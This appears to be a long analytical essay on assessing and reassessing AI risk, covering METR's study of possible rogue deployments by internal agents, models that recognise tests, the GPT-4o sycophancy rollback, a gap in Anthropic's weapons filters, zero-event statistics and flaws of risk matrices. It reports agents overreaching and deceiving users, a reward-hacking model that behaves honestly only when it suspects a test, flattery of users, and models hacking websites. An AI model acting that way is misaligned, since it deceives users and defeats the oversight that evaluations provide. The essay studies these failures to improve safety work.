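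*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that it shares a building with employees of AI companies and that some of its staff have close social ties to them. Gyges notes that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. The last point is the strongest, because METR has shown that it will publish criticism but cannot stop Anthropic from using or releasing a model.

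### Four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is about the internal use of AI models. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR studied the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and supervised them. METR wrote a private report for each company before publishing a joint one.

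The question was whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR organised its evidence as a detective might:

- **Means.** METR set the models hard, open-ended tasks, including hacking its own infrastructure. It also drew on MirrorCode, a test in which agents rebuild complex programs without seeing the original code. Agents could complete some tasks that would take a person weeks.
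- **Motive.** It collected incidents in which agents had knowingly gone beyond what users wanted, and METR (2026) plotted them by how far the agent overreached and how deceptive it was.
- **Opportunity.** It asked whether an attempt could succeed against the companies' safeguards.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They lacked the means to make one highly robust, so a company that noticed and responded could probably have shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

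"Plausibly" makes this a weak claim about likelihood, since METR did not say that such a deployment was probable or had happened. Dividing the risk into means, motive and opportunity is still useful because all three must be present, so a company can work on removing whichever is easiest. The division also applies to the Hugging Face incident, where the goal of cheating on an evaluation was motive enough without any catastrophic plan.

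The companies could not veto the joint report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could withdraw unannounced before approving the use of its private information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and then left. Companies could also remove details without a note in the text unless METR thought those details highly relevant. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central, partly to protect its working relationships. These arrangements probably made the findings milder, which is a reason to take the unfavourable ones seriously.

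### Models that recognise a test

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, too.

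Recognising a test is harmful only if it changes the model's behaviour, and an experiment in Anthropic's Risk Report shows that it can. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward by cheating. They gave it coding tasks that it could not solve honestly, and it often cheated. When they described the same tasks as a test for cheating, it cheated much less, and often wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators wanted honesty. The description made no significant difference to the same model before this training.

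That pattern can make a good result almost worthless. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerously misaligned, that a test exposes 90% of those when they do not recognise it, and that it wrongly fails 5% of sound models. A model that passes then has only about a 1.2% chance of being misaligned. Now suppose that misaligned models recognise the test 96% of the time and behave well whenever they do. The test then exposes only 3.6% of them, and a model that passes has a 10.1% chance of being misaligned, about the same as before the test.

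The calculation is pessimistic, because AISI's 96% counts all cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test, including any in which it was unsure or did not act on the suspicion. The difference between how often it suspects a test in tests and in real work matters most. If the model also suspected a test in 95% of its ordinary tasks, and behaved well whenever it did, its behaviour in tests would be a fair guide to its behaviour in use. The danger is that a model can tell tests from real work and behave well only in tests. Assessors should therefore measure how often a model suspects a test during real use and compare that with the rate in tests.

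Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessments. Mowshowitz replies that it undermines them far more if the model is dangerous, and the experiment with Opus 4.8 also suggests this. Newer models behaved better in the test that Mythos 5 handled so badly, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic also disagree over whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated explains the change. Better behaviour in a test cannot settle this, because it would be expected under either explanation.

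Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by giving the model tools that respond like real ones. They can also study behaviour during actual work, where there is no test to recognise. This is one advantage of a cautious period of internal use before release, provided the company has first made sure a misbehaving model could do little damage. But AISI's researchers think supervising real work is getting harder too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the team expected.

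### A release that OpenAI delayed

Despite these weaknesses, an assessment can change a company's plans. In August 2026, the month after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI delayed a model's release, citing a safety review, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

Evaluation awareness gives less reason to doubt bad results than good ones, because it usually makes a model look better than it is. A model that behaves deceptively even though it may suspect a test is likely to be at least as bad in use. A failed alignment test is therefore a stronger reason to hold a model back than a passed test is to release it.

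The delay is some evidence that companies don't assess models only to justify what they have already decided, although OpenAI had strong reasons to be careful so soon after the incident, and delaying a release is a milder step than cancelling it. The question of internal use remains open, because postponing a release does not by itself keep a model away from its developer's own code.

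## Reassessing risk after release

Release gives assessors their first large record of how people use a model. It also changes the risk, because the users, their aims and the model's tools may differ from those in the tests.

| Change after release | Effect on likelihood | Effect on severity |
|---|---|---|
| More users | More harmful events a year, even at the same rate per use | One fault can affect millions of people at once |
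| Determined misusers | Higher, because they keep looking for ways past the safeguards | Higher if they choose bigger targets |
| New tools and prompting methods | Higher, because more attempts succeed | Higher if the model can now act as well as advise |
| Updates | Up or down | Up or down |
| Dependence by users | Higher, because people check answers less | Higher, because people act on answers about their health or money |

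New prompting methods are easy to overlook because the developer hasn't changed anything. A criminal can use one, such as the step-by-step prompting that improved GPT-3's performance, as soon as someone publishes it.

People who misuse models also adapt to the safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits Anthropic to maintaining protections against biological and chemical weapons, but offers no guarantees against "continually adaptive attackers". Anthropic's threat-intelligence report (2026) on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 uses speed, scale and depth to assess how much AI helped each attacker. Working faster lets an attacker make more attempts, which raises the likelihood of harm, and getting deeper into a victim's systems increases the damage when an attempt succeeds.

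### From guesses to rates

Before a medical chatbot's release, experts might guess that it will give dangerous advice about doses between once in 1,000 conversations and once in 10 million. After release, an automated monitor checks two million conversations and staff confirm 40 dangerous answers. The observed rate is 2 in 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 2.7 in 100,000. This narrows the range of estimates from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of about two.

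The monitor will have missed some cases. Staff can estimate how many by adding known dangerous answers to the data and counting how many it catches. If it catches 80%, a measured rate of 2 in 100,000 should be corrected to 2.5 in 100,000.

Often the count is zero, which is harder to interpret. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch and colleagues urged surgeons not to assume that a technique is safe just because no patient has yet been harmed. They recommended the "rule of three", which the statistician Hanley had set out in 1983.

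Let p be the chance of a harmful event in one use. The chance of n uses without any such event is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the upper 95% bound on p, set that chance to 5% and solve:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n

The last line holds because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. After 10,000 trials with no harmful event, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. On a service with a million uses a day, that bound is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 300 harmful events a day.

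The developer would need three million trials without an event to bring the bound down to one event a day, and about 1.1 billion to bring it down to one a year. That is more trials than any plausible test programme could run, but only three years of use at that scale. Much of the evidence about rare accidents therefore has to come from use.

The bound is the highest rate of harm that the test cannot exclude, so it is a poor estimate of the actual rate. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that such deliberately cautious figures can backfire in later decisions, and write that "It is better to be candid than conservative". Suppose a chatbot's current version causes harm in 2 of every 10,000 uses, and a new version has completed 10,000 uses without harm. The new version's bound is 3 in 10,000, so a developer who compares that with the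 old rate will keep the old version. But if the new version were as harmful as the old one, it would have had only a 14% chance of completing those uses without harm, so it is probably safer unless the developer has other reasons to distrust it. Winkler and colleagues would start from everything already known, including how similar versions behaved, and adjust it in light of the new data.

### Where the rule of three fails

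According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, the rule requires independent events, only two possible outcomes and a constant probability. Accidents among ordinary users of an unchanged model roughly meet these conditions. Updating the model weakens the case for counting earlier trials, and the probability is not constant if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

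Random testing is a poor guide to misuse because adversaries choose their prompts. A model might refuse 10,000 dangerous requests in a row, yet one odd phrase could get past its refusals 90% of the time. Random testing would almost never include that phrase. Once an attacker finds it and posts it on a forum, 5,000 people might try it and 4,500 succeed. Their attempts also aren't independent, since they all copied the same trick. For misuse, a refusal rate is less informative than whether skilled attackers found a way through and how long they took.

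The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed a harmful event. If monitoring detects only a fraction d of them, the bound becomes:

p ≈ 3/(d × n)

This correction can be very large. The rud.is security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's monitors checked only 0.2% of one type of internal traffic, the type in which its recent cybersecurity incidents occurred. At that rate, a million requests with no alert would include only 2,000 checked requests, and the bound would be 0.15% instead of 0.0003%.

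Some attackers also spread their work over many requests that each look harmless, so an assessor who counts harmful requests could record zero while a campaign is under way. rud.is reports that this is partly why Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model praised almost any idea and supported delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

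OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated evaluations before release gave generally good results, and that the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly identified sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company's leaders gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

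Those numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating. If people tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their approval will do well in a test that measures it. OpenAI believes the new reward helped weaken the main reward that had kept flattery in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

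A small trial is also likely to miss the worst consequences. If, hypothetically, such answers would seriously harm one user in 100,000, a trial with 50,000 people has about a 61% chance of including none of those users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the same rate would mean about 5,000 people seriously harmed.

The company's safety tests focused on malicious users and on high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. Tests for the model's own misbehaviour, such as deception, mostly tracked progress and did not directly block a launch. Those priorities make sense if only the severity of each case matters, but they neglect a fault that does modest harm to each of hundreds of millions of people.

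OpenAI reversed the update quickly, and the whole episode lasted about five days. By Sunday 27 April staff could see something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got it back first and that paying users were due to follow later on 29 April.

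OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also concluded that no launch is "small". Each change in the April update had looked beneficial by itself, and the trouble seems to have come from combining them, which a developer would miss if it assessed only the individual changes.

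### The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters

Users could see the flattery and noticed it within days, but Anthropic's failure produced no visible sign. In May 2025 the company began deploying models with classifiers, filters meant to block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026, they did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors could not have screened out even fairly unsophisticated attackers.

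The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received a record of what the classifiers would have caught. Because d was zero in the formula above, Anthropic could not infer anything about misuse from eleven months without an alert.

Anthropic later used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to search the messages people had sent during the gap. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could serve both harmless and harmful purposes, but no clear misuse.

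This result is less reassuring when counted by person than by exchange. Finding no cases in 133 million exchanges gives an upper bound of about 1 in 44 million. But one person might work on building a weapon over many exchanges, so people are the better unit, and finding no cases among 50,000 people gives an upper bound of about 1 in 17,000. At that rate, a service with 100 million users could have about 6,000 would-be attackers. Contractors may also differ from the public, and the search may have missed cases, so the review provides little evidence about the risk of leaving the filters off for everyone.

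Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it expects an attacker to need help repeatedly over weeks. Mowshowitz is less sure, since an attacker stuck on one problem might need only one good answer. Short conversations also do not prove each person got little help, because the contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each.

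The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report, which did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. In August the company raised the February rating for these weapons from "very low" to "low" because it now estimated that the safeguards would let more harm through. It had found no attack, and the February models themselves were no more dangerous than it had thought.

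A small gap can affect that estimate, as some invented figures show. If classifiers stop 95% of the dangerous requests they check, 5% get through. If 2% of dangerous requests arrive by a route with no classifiers, the share getting through rises to 6.9%. If attackers learn about the route and send 20% of their requests that way, it rises to 24%. The last case is plausible, because Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors.

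Anthropic also took the discovery as a sign of "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This is the best reason for the new rating, and it applies to the company's other safeguards until someone checks them.

### Withdrawing a model

OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o because it ran the model on its own computers. A commentator quoted by the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that nobody could have rolled back an open-source model this way. Its developer can publish a corrected version, but people may keep using the old one, and those who want its dangerous abilities have a strong reason to.

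Whether a developer can withdraw a model after release affects how much testing the model needs beforehand. If a model produces no harmful events in 10,000 trials, the upper bound on its rate is 3 harmful events in 10,000 uses. If the developer hosts that model, which is used a million times a day, and withdraws it after five days, there could be up to 1,500 harmful events. If the developer instead publishes the weights and use halves every year, the copies will eventually be used about 527 million times, with up to 158,000 harmful events. To lower that bound to 1,500, the developer would need more than a million clean trials, about a hundred times as many.

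More trials of the original model would not be enough, because anyone with the weights can change it. Testers also need to assess copies with the refusals trained out, and they should not count filters or account bans as protection if a user can avoid them by running the model elsewhere. They need a larger safety margin for prompting methods that nobody has invented yet, since the model will still be available when someone does. The developer will see little of what people do with their copies, so it loses most of the evidence from use and the power to act on it.

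A developer can reduce the uncertainty by hosting a model for some months before publishing its weights. That would show roughly how often ordinary users come to harm. It would reveal less about attackers who plan to modify the model, so the developer would still need the tests on altered copies.

Hosting helps only if the developer notices the problem. If noticing takes eleven months, the hosted model in the example will have had about 330 million uses and lost much of its advantage over the downloadable one. In another incident in April 2026, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unauthorised access to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological filters that block answers. Anthropic found out only through an outside tip, though it then contained the problem within 90 minutes.

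Even if a developer withdraws a model promptly, users keep the answers they have already received, and competitors may have used those answers to train other models, a practice called distillation. According to rud.is, Anthropic defines a successful distillation attack as one involving roughly 10,000 or more transcripts. People who depend on the model may also suffer when it is gone, so the developer should plan what they will use instead.

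### When to reassess

In its proposed Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) wants developers to publish a system card, a document describing a model and its tests, when they release an advanced model or add a major new capability. It also wants a risk report at least every six months. Those are sensible minimums, but neither would reliably catch a failure like the flattering update or the missing filters. A developer should also reassess when:

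- several small updates together change how the model behaves, even if each passed its own test;
- the model gains a tool, a longer memory or access to more sensitive systems;
- outsiders publish a prompting method that markedly raises its abilities or defeats its refusals;
- the measured rate of a harm passes a level set in advance, or staff confirm a single case of a very severe one;
- many people start using the model for something the original assessment did not cover;
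- a safeguard fails, or staff find traffic that it never covered;
- another developer reports an incident that could have happened here.

Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic did not notice three cases in which its models hacked real websites until events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old test records.

The reassessment can be narrow. If a model is given a new browser tool, for example, the developer needs to test what it can do online but may not need to repeat the biology tests. Reporting an incident by the legal deadline does not settle whether the model should stay available.

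Regular reviews need to start from something other than the last report. Anthropic's February review missed the contractor platforms because they were not on its list of places where harm could arise. The reviewers would probably have found the gap if they had started with every route by which anyone could reach a model and sent a harmless test request through each one to see whether the filters responded.

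### Experimenting on the public

One objection to relying on evidence from use is that the developer is experimenting on people who never agreed to take part. A medical researcher would need the patients' consent and an ethics committee's approval. ChatGPT's users had neither protection when OpenAI updated the model in April 2025. OpenAI did not proactively announce the update, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

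OpenAI argues that tests cannot catch everything and that real use helps reveal subtle or new problems. Its best example is dependence on the model. People had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much even a year earlier. A laboratory test could hardly have shown how many people would come to rely on it this way, because the habit developed over time. The rule of three supports the same argument for rare accidents, since no developer can run a billion trials before release.

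The answer is much weaker for the flattery itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published specification for its models had a section on avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI knew about the danger, could have written a test for it, and had testers who sensed that something was wrong. The problem surfaced in real use only because the company had not looked for it properly.

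Even when a harm can appear only in use, the developer can limit how many people it exposes. If OpenAI had given the update to 1% of its weekly users, five million people would have had it, and some of them would probably have complained just as quickly. OpenAI has since planned an "alpha" phase for some updates, in which users volunteer to try a new version before launch. Volunteers know they are testing, which answers much of the objection, but they are probably more confident with technology and less vulnerable than the average user. If they report good results, the developer should therefore release the update gradually, with someone watching for harm at each step and ready to reverse the release.

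None of this justifies waiting for evidence from use when the first incident could kill thousands of people, or when the developer is about to publish the weights and could do little about problems it discovered afterwards.

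## Multiplying severity by likelihood, and where risk matrices fail

A developer usually has one safety budget for many possible harms, from bad advice about drug doses to an engineered virus. It can compare them by expected harm, which is severity multiplied by likelihood. If it always buys the largest reduction in expected harm for its money, it will prevent the most harm on average. Ranking the harms by severity alone would spend the whole budget on the worst event anyone could imagine, and ranking them by likelihood alone would spend it all on trivial faults.

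The biggest risk is not always the best one to spend money on. Suppose one harm causes 20 expected deaths a year, and $10 million of safeguards would cut that to 18. Another causes 5, and the same money would cut it to 1. The second purchase saves twice as many lives.

### What the multiplication assumes

An assessor can add outcomes together only in a common unit. To total deaths and financial losses, for example, the assessor has to put a dollar value on a death. The assessor also needs usable probabilities. If a harm would kill 1,000 people and its yearly probability is anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, the expected deaths are between 0.01 and 10 a year, and a better estimate of the death toll would hardly narrow that range.

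The sum is also the same for many small losses as for one large loss if their averages match. Ten certain deaths a year count the same as a yearly 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths. Most people would probably not consider these equally bad, and there are practical reasons to worry more about the second. Hospitals that can treat ten patients would be overwhelmed by a million, and a society can learn from small accidents while it can still prevent the next one.

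The same problem arises with money. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $10 million this year because an AI model fails. The expected loss is $100 million. If the failures are independent, about ten companies will lose money, and the number will almost never exceed 25. If all the companies use one model that fails everywhere at once, the expected loss is still $100 million, but it comes from a 1% chance of losing $10 billion. An insurer that could comfortably cover the independent losses might go bankrupt if all the companies lost money at once.

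GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns of this kind of correlated loss, because a few companies supply most of the underlying models. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic similarly warned investors in the filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity.

An assessor can still multiply severity by likelihood by counting collapsed hospitals and bankrupt insurers as part of the severity. That seems better than abandoning expected harm, though it does not settle how much weight to give extreme outcomes whose probabilities are tiny or unknown.

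### How large a harm counts as catastrophic

Laws and company policies mostly measure severity in deaths, injuries and money. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at 100 people, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The final number also matters outside California because, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, the law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

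OpenAI sets a much higher threshold in its Preparedness Framework, where "severe harm" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company chose this threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. For legal purposes it uses a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which adopts California's figures but mentions only deaths, not serious injuries.

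| | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 dead | $1 billion |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic, Risk Report | Described in words | Described in words |

An attack that killed 400 people would be catastrophic under California law but not "severe" under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI acknowledges that its two documents may define catastrophe differently and says its safeguards also cover many smaller harms. Even so, a reader who reads that a model poses no significant risk of "severe harm" needs to know which threshold the company used.

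The definitions also imply different dollar values for a life. SB 53 equates 50 people with $1 billion, or $20 million each. If OpenAI's "thousands" means 2,000 people and its "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, the value is $100 million each. Neither text presents these figures as the value of a life, and legislators tend to pick round numbers. But an assessor who adds deaths to dollars has to choose some figure, and a fivefold difference could change which of two harms ranks higher.

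Anthropic describes catastrophic harm in words, without a numerical threshold. Its policy proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), recommends a legal definition in line with SB 53 but phrases it as "significant death, injury, or damage". The quantity to be estimated in its August Risk Report is the "expected total unmitigated catastrophic harm" from misaligned models, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report. Readers have to take "catastrophic" there in roughly its ordinary sense. This lets the company include harms that cause no deaths, such as a dangerous shift of power between nations. It also makes the company's ratings harder to check, because two careful people could disagree about whether an event that killed 200 people was catastrophic.

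A numerical threshold is best for deciding what a developer must report, since everyone can tell which side an event falls on. It is a poor measure of severity because it puts 60 deaths and 60 million in the same class. SB 53's threshold is also imprecise about likelihood, because "foreseeable and material" could describe a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

### Harms that a death toll misses

*Irreversibility* can make two harms with the same immediate cost very different. A cyberattack that shuts down a power grid might cost $1 billion a week. The loss is $2 billion if engineers restore the grid in two weeks, but $52 billion if the attack destroys equipment that takes a year to replace. If nobody can repair the damage, the total depends on how many years the assessor counts and how much weight they give to later years. So it helps to record a harm's expected duration alongside its immediate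 size. For a model that has escaped its developer's control, the duration may be the most important thing to estimate.

A total in dollars also fails to show how a loss is spread across people. Suppose one person with $100,000 loses $99,000, while in another case 99,000 people with the same savings lose $1 each. Both losses total $99,000, but if halving someone's wealth is equally bad however rich they are, a common assumption in economics, the first is nearly five times as bad. Spread also affects which harms count under the law. If criminals used a model to steal $20,000 from each of 100,000 people in separate frauds, the $2 billion total might not count under SB 53 because no single incident caused it.

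Some harms, such as a manipulated election or years of discrimination in hiring, have no agreed equivalent in deaths or dollars. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but describes its approach to harmful manipulation as still at an early stage. Leaving a harm with no agreed equivalent out of the sum in effect counts it as zero. Making up a figure may be no better, because readers will see a precise total and not notice that it includes a guess. It is more honest to describe the harm in its own terms, such as the number of voters reached and whether officials could rerun the election, and to list it next to the total.

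### Pricing a disaster before it happens

Insurers normally estimate losses from past claims, but there are none for an AI catastrophe. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose borrowing a method from terrorism insurance. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, private insurers faced the same lack of data, and Congress created a programme in which the federal government shares their losses from very large attacks.

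Since 2016 this programme has included a yearly "data call", in which the Treasury writes a detailed scenario and insurers estimate what it would cost them. Participation has been compulsory since 2017, except for companies with less than $10 million in relevant premiums. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The Treasury supplies the coordinates of the crash and tells insurers to assume that cloud service returns within 168 hours. The insurers then estimate the property damage, economic losses and disability claims, and work out how much they and the government would each bear. In a modelled attack on nuclear power plants that released radioactive material, total losses exceeded $240 billion.

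Carpenter and his co-authors want the government to do the same for AI. The cost would be small, as the terrorism programme spends only $4 million to $7 million a year. Private exercises reach fewer companies. Those run by Lloyd's, the London insurance market, involved 57 underwriting firms in 2023, while the Treasury's covered an estimated 700 or more companies in 2017. The theory behind the proposal comes from an earlier paper. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main obstacle to analysing AI catastrophes is that analysts cannot list the events whose probabilities they would estimate. People tend to imagine only disasters like those they have already seen, and writing new scenarios every year would push them to consider other kinds.

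AI disasters might be harder for insurers to price than terrorist attacks, because they could be global and one could set off another. The proposal's best answer is that much of the damage would be familiar, so insurers could reuse what they know about pandemics and cyberattacks. For example, a virus kills in the same way whether or not an AI model helped to design it. This approach works much less well for loss of control over an AI, which has no close precedent.

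Carpenter and colleagues also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less emphasis to implausible catastrophes. That is doubtful, because the part of the exercise they describe estimates what a scenario would cost if it happened, not how likely it is. A widely reported figure of $240 billion could easily frighten people more. If the yearly probability of such an event were between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, the expected loss would be anywhere from $240 million to $240,000 a year. Insurers also have little reason to count harm that no policy covers, which would include most harms that have no price. The proposal is cheap enough to be worth trying as a way to get better estimates of severity, but someone else would have to supply the likelihoods.

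### The risk matrix

Many organisations skip the multiplication and use a risk matrix, a grid that turns a band of likelihood and a band of severity into a rating. Here is a simple one for deaths caused by a model:

| Probability each year | Under 10 deaths | 10 to 100 deaths | Over 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 0.1 | Medium | High | High |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 0.01 | Low | Low | Medium |

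In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) observed that national and international standards had encouraged organisations to adopt these grids, though hardly anyone had tested whether they improved decisions. His mathematical analysis found several faults, all of which are present in the grid above.

A risk matrix can rank the smaller of two risks higher. One harm has a yearly probability of 0.09 and would kill 90 people, so it causes 8.1 expected deaths a year. Another has a probability of 0.11 and would kill 11, which gives 1.2. The first risk is nearly seven times as large, but the matrix rates it medium and the second high, because their probabilities fall on either side of the boundary at 0.1 and both death tolls fall in the same severity band, from 10 to 100.

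The grid also gives the same rating to very different risks, which Cox calls "range compression". The middle cell covers everything from 0.1 to 10 expected deaths a year. The problem is worse in the last column, where the cells have no upper limit. A 0.9% chance of a million deaths is 9,000 expected deaths a year, yet the grid rates it medium, lower than the harm that causes 1.2 expected deaths. This matters especially for AI because the outcomes that most worry people would all fall in that column.

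Cox calculated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Suppose a two-by-two grid rates a risk high if both likelihood and severity are in the upper half of their scales, medium if only one is, and low if neither is. The grid cannot rank two risks with the same rating, so choosing between them amounts to flipping a coin, according to the management blog Eight to Late (2009). If one risk is medium and the other is not, the grid may put them in the wrong order. Only a comparison of high with low is certain to be right. If risks are spread evenly over the grid, a quarter are high and a quarter are low, so the chance that a random pair contains one of each is 2 × ¼ × ¼, or one in eight.

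The results can even be worse than chance when severe harms are rare and mild ones common, as they usually are. Put the boundaries of the two-by-two grid at a probability of 0.5 and at 50 deaths, and consider three harms:

| Probability | Deaths | Expected deaths | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 10 | 6.5 | Medium |
| 0.35 | 40 | 14 | Low |
| 0.10 | 65 | 6.5 | Medium |

The largest risk gets the lowest rating. A manager who ignored the grid and tossed a coin would do better on average.

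Two people following the same instructions can also rate the same risk differently. Suppose a cyberattack on a hospital has a 5% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 90% chance of killing nobody and a 10% chance of killing 500 people. An assessor who uses the average of 50 deaths will rate it medium on the three-by-three grid, while a colleague who uses the worst case will rate it high.

### Scores that should not be multiplied

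Some organisations number the bands from 1 to 5 and multiply the numbers, which makes the result look like expected harm. But the numbers only put the bands in order, like finishing places in a race, so level 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as level 2. A harm with likelihood 2 and severity 5 scores 10, and one with likelihood 4 and severity 3 scores 12. If the organisation labelled the five levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 instead, the levels would stay in the same order, but the scores would become 20 and 12. The scores can't show which of these two risks is larger, because their ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of labels.

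In practice the error often has a direction. Severity levels commonly rise by a factor of ten, as likelihood levels may too. Suppose severity 1 means one death and severity 5 means 10,000, while likelihood 1 means a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 and likelihood 5 means near certainty:

| Likelihood | Severity | Expected deaths a year | Levels multiplied | Levels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1 in 10,000) | 5 (10,000 deaths) | 1 | 5 | 6 |
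| 3 (1 in 100) | 3 (100 deaths) | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 (1 in 100) | 2 (10 deaths) | 0.1 | 6 | 5 |

Multiplying the levels puts the rare catastrophe last, although it is ten times as large as the harm above which it should rank. Adding them gives the right order. On these scales each level is a logarithm, and to multiply two quantities one adds their logarithms:

log(probability × severity) = log(probability) + log(severity)

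So an organisation that multiplies such scores systematically marks down the harms at the corners of the grid, including unlikely disasters.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sorts dangerous abilities into three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Tier 2 in cybersecurity means a model can substantially help small groups of attackers, while Tier 2 in biology means it can meaningfully help novices make known weapons. These tiers describe what a model can do, and they are useful for choosing safeguards within each field. But a Tier 2 rating in cybersecurity does not represent the same expected harm as one in biology, so averaging the two would be a mistake.

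### What matrices are good for

The main argument for matrices is practical. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, finds that they keep a workshop on track, produce quick results and present complicated information clearly. The discussion they prompt is sometimes more useful than the rating. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* also reports the argument that officials are more likely to use a simple ranking in a crisis. It still advises against relying on one, particularly when some risks are orders of magnitude larger than others. This advice applies to AI, where risks do differ by orders of magnitude.

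In a reply to Cox, Talbot accepts his conclusions but objects that his examples are badly designed matrices and that people rarely use two-by-two grids. Talbot adds that if a list has more than 20 or 30 risks, some probably need combining, and that poor resolution matters less for a short list. These points are fair, but a reversal needs only two risks, and the three-by-three grid above produced one with ordinary boundaries. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells an example from Cox in which a US military standard's matrix leads to the same mistake with fuel leaks.

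A better defence is that bands avoid implying more precision than crude data supports. If experts know a probability only to within a factor of ten, writing "0.037" overstates what they know. But a matrix can also overstate it. When the evidence would fit any of four cells, someone has to pick one, and the finished chart doesn't show that the other three were also plausible.

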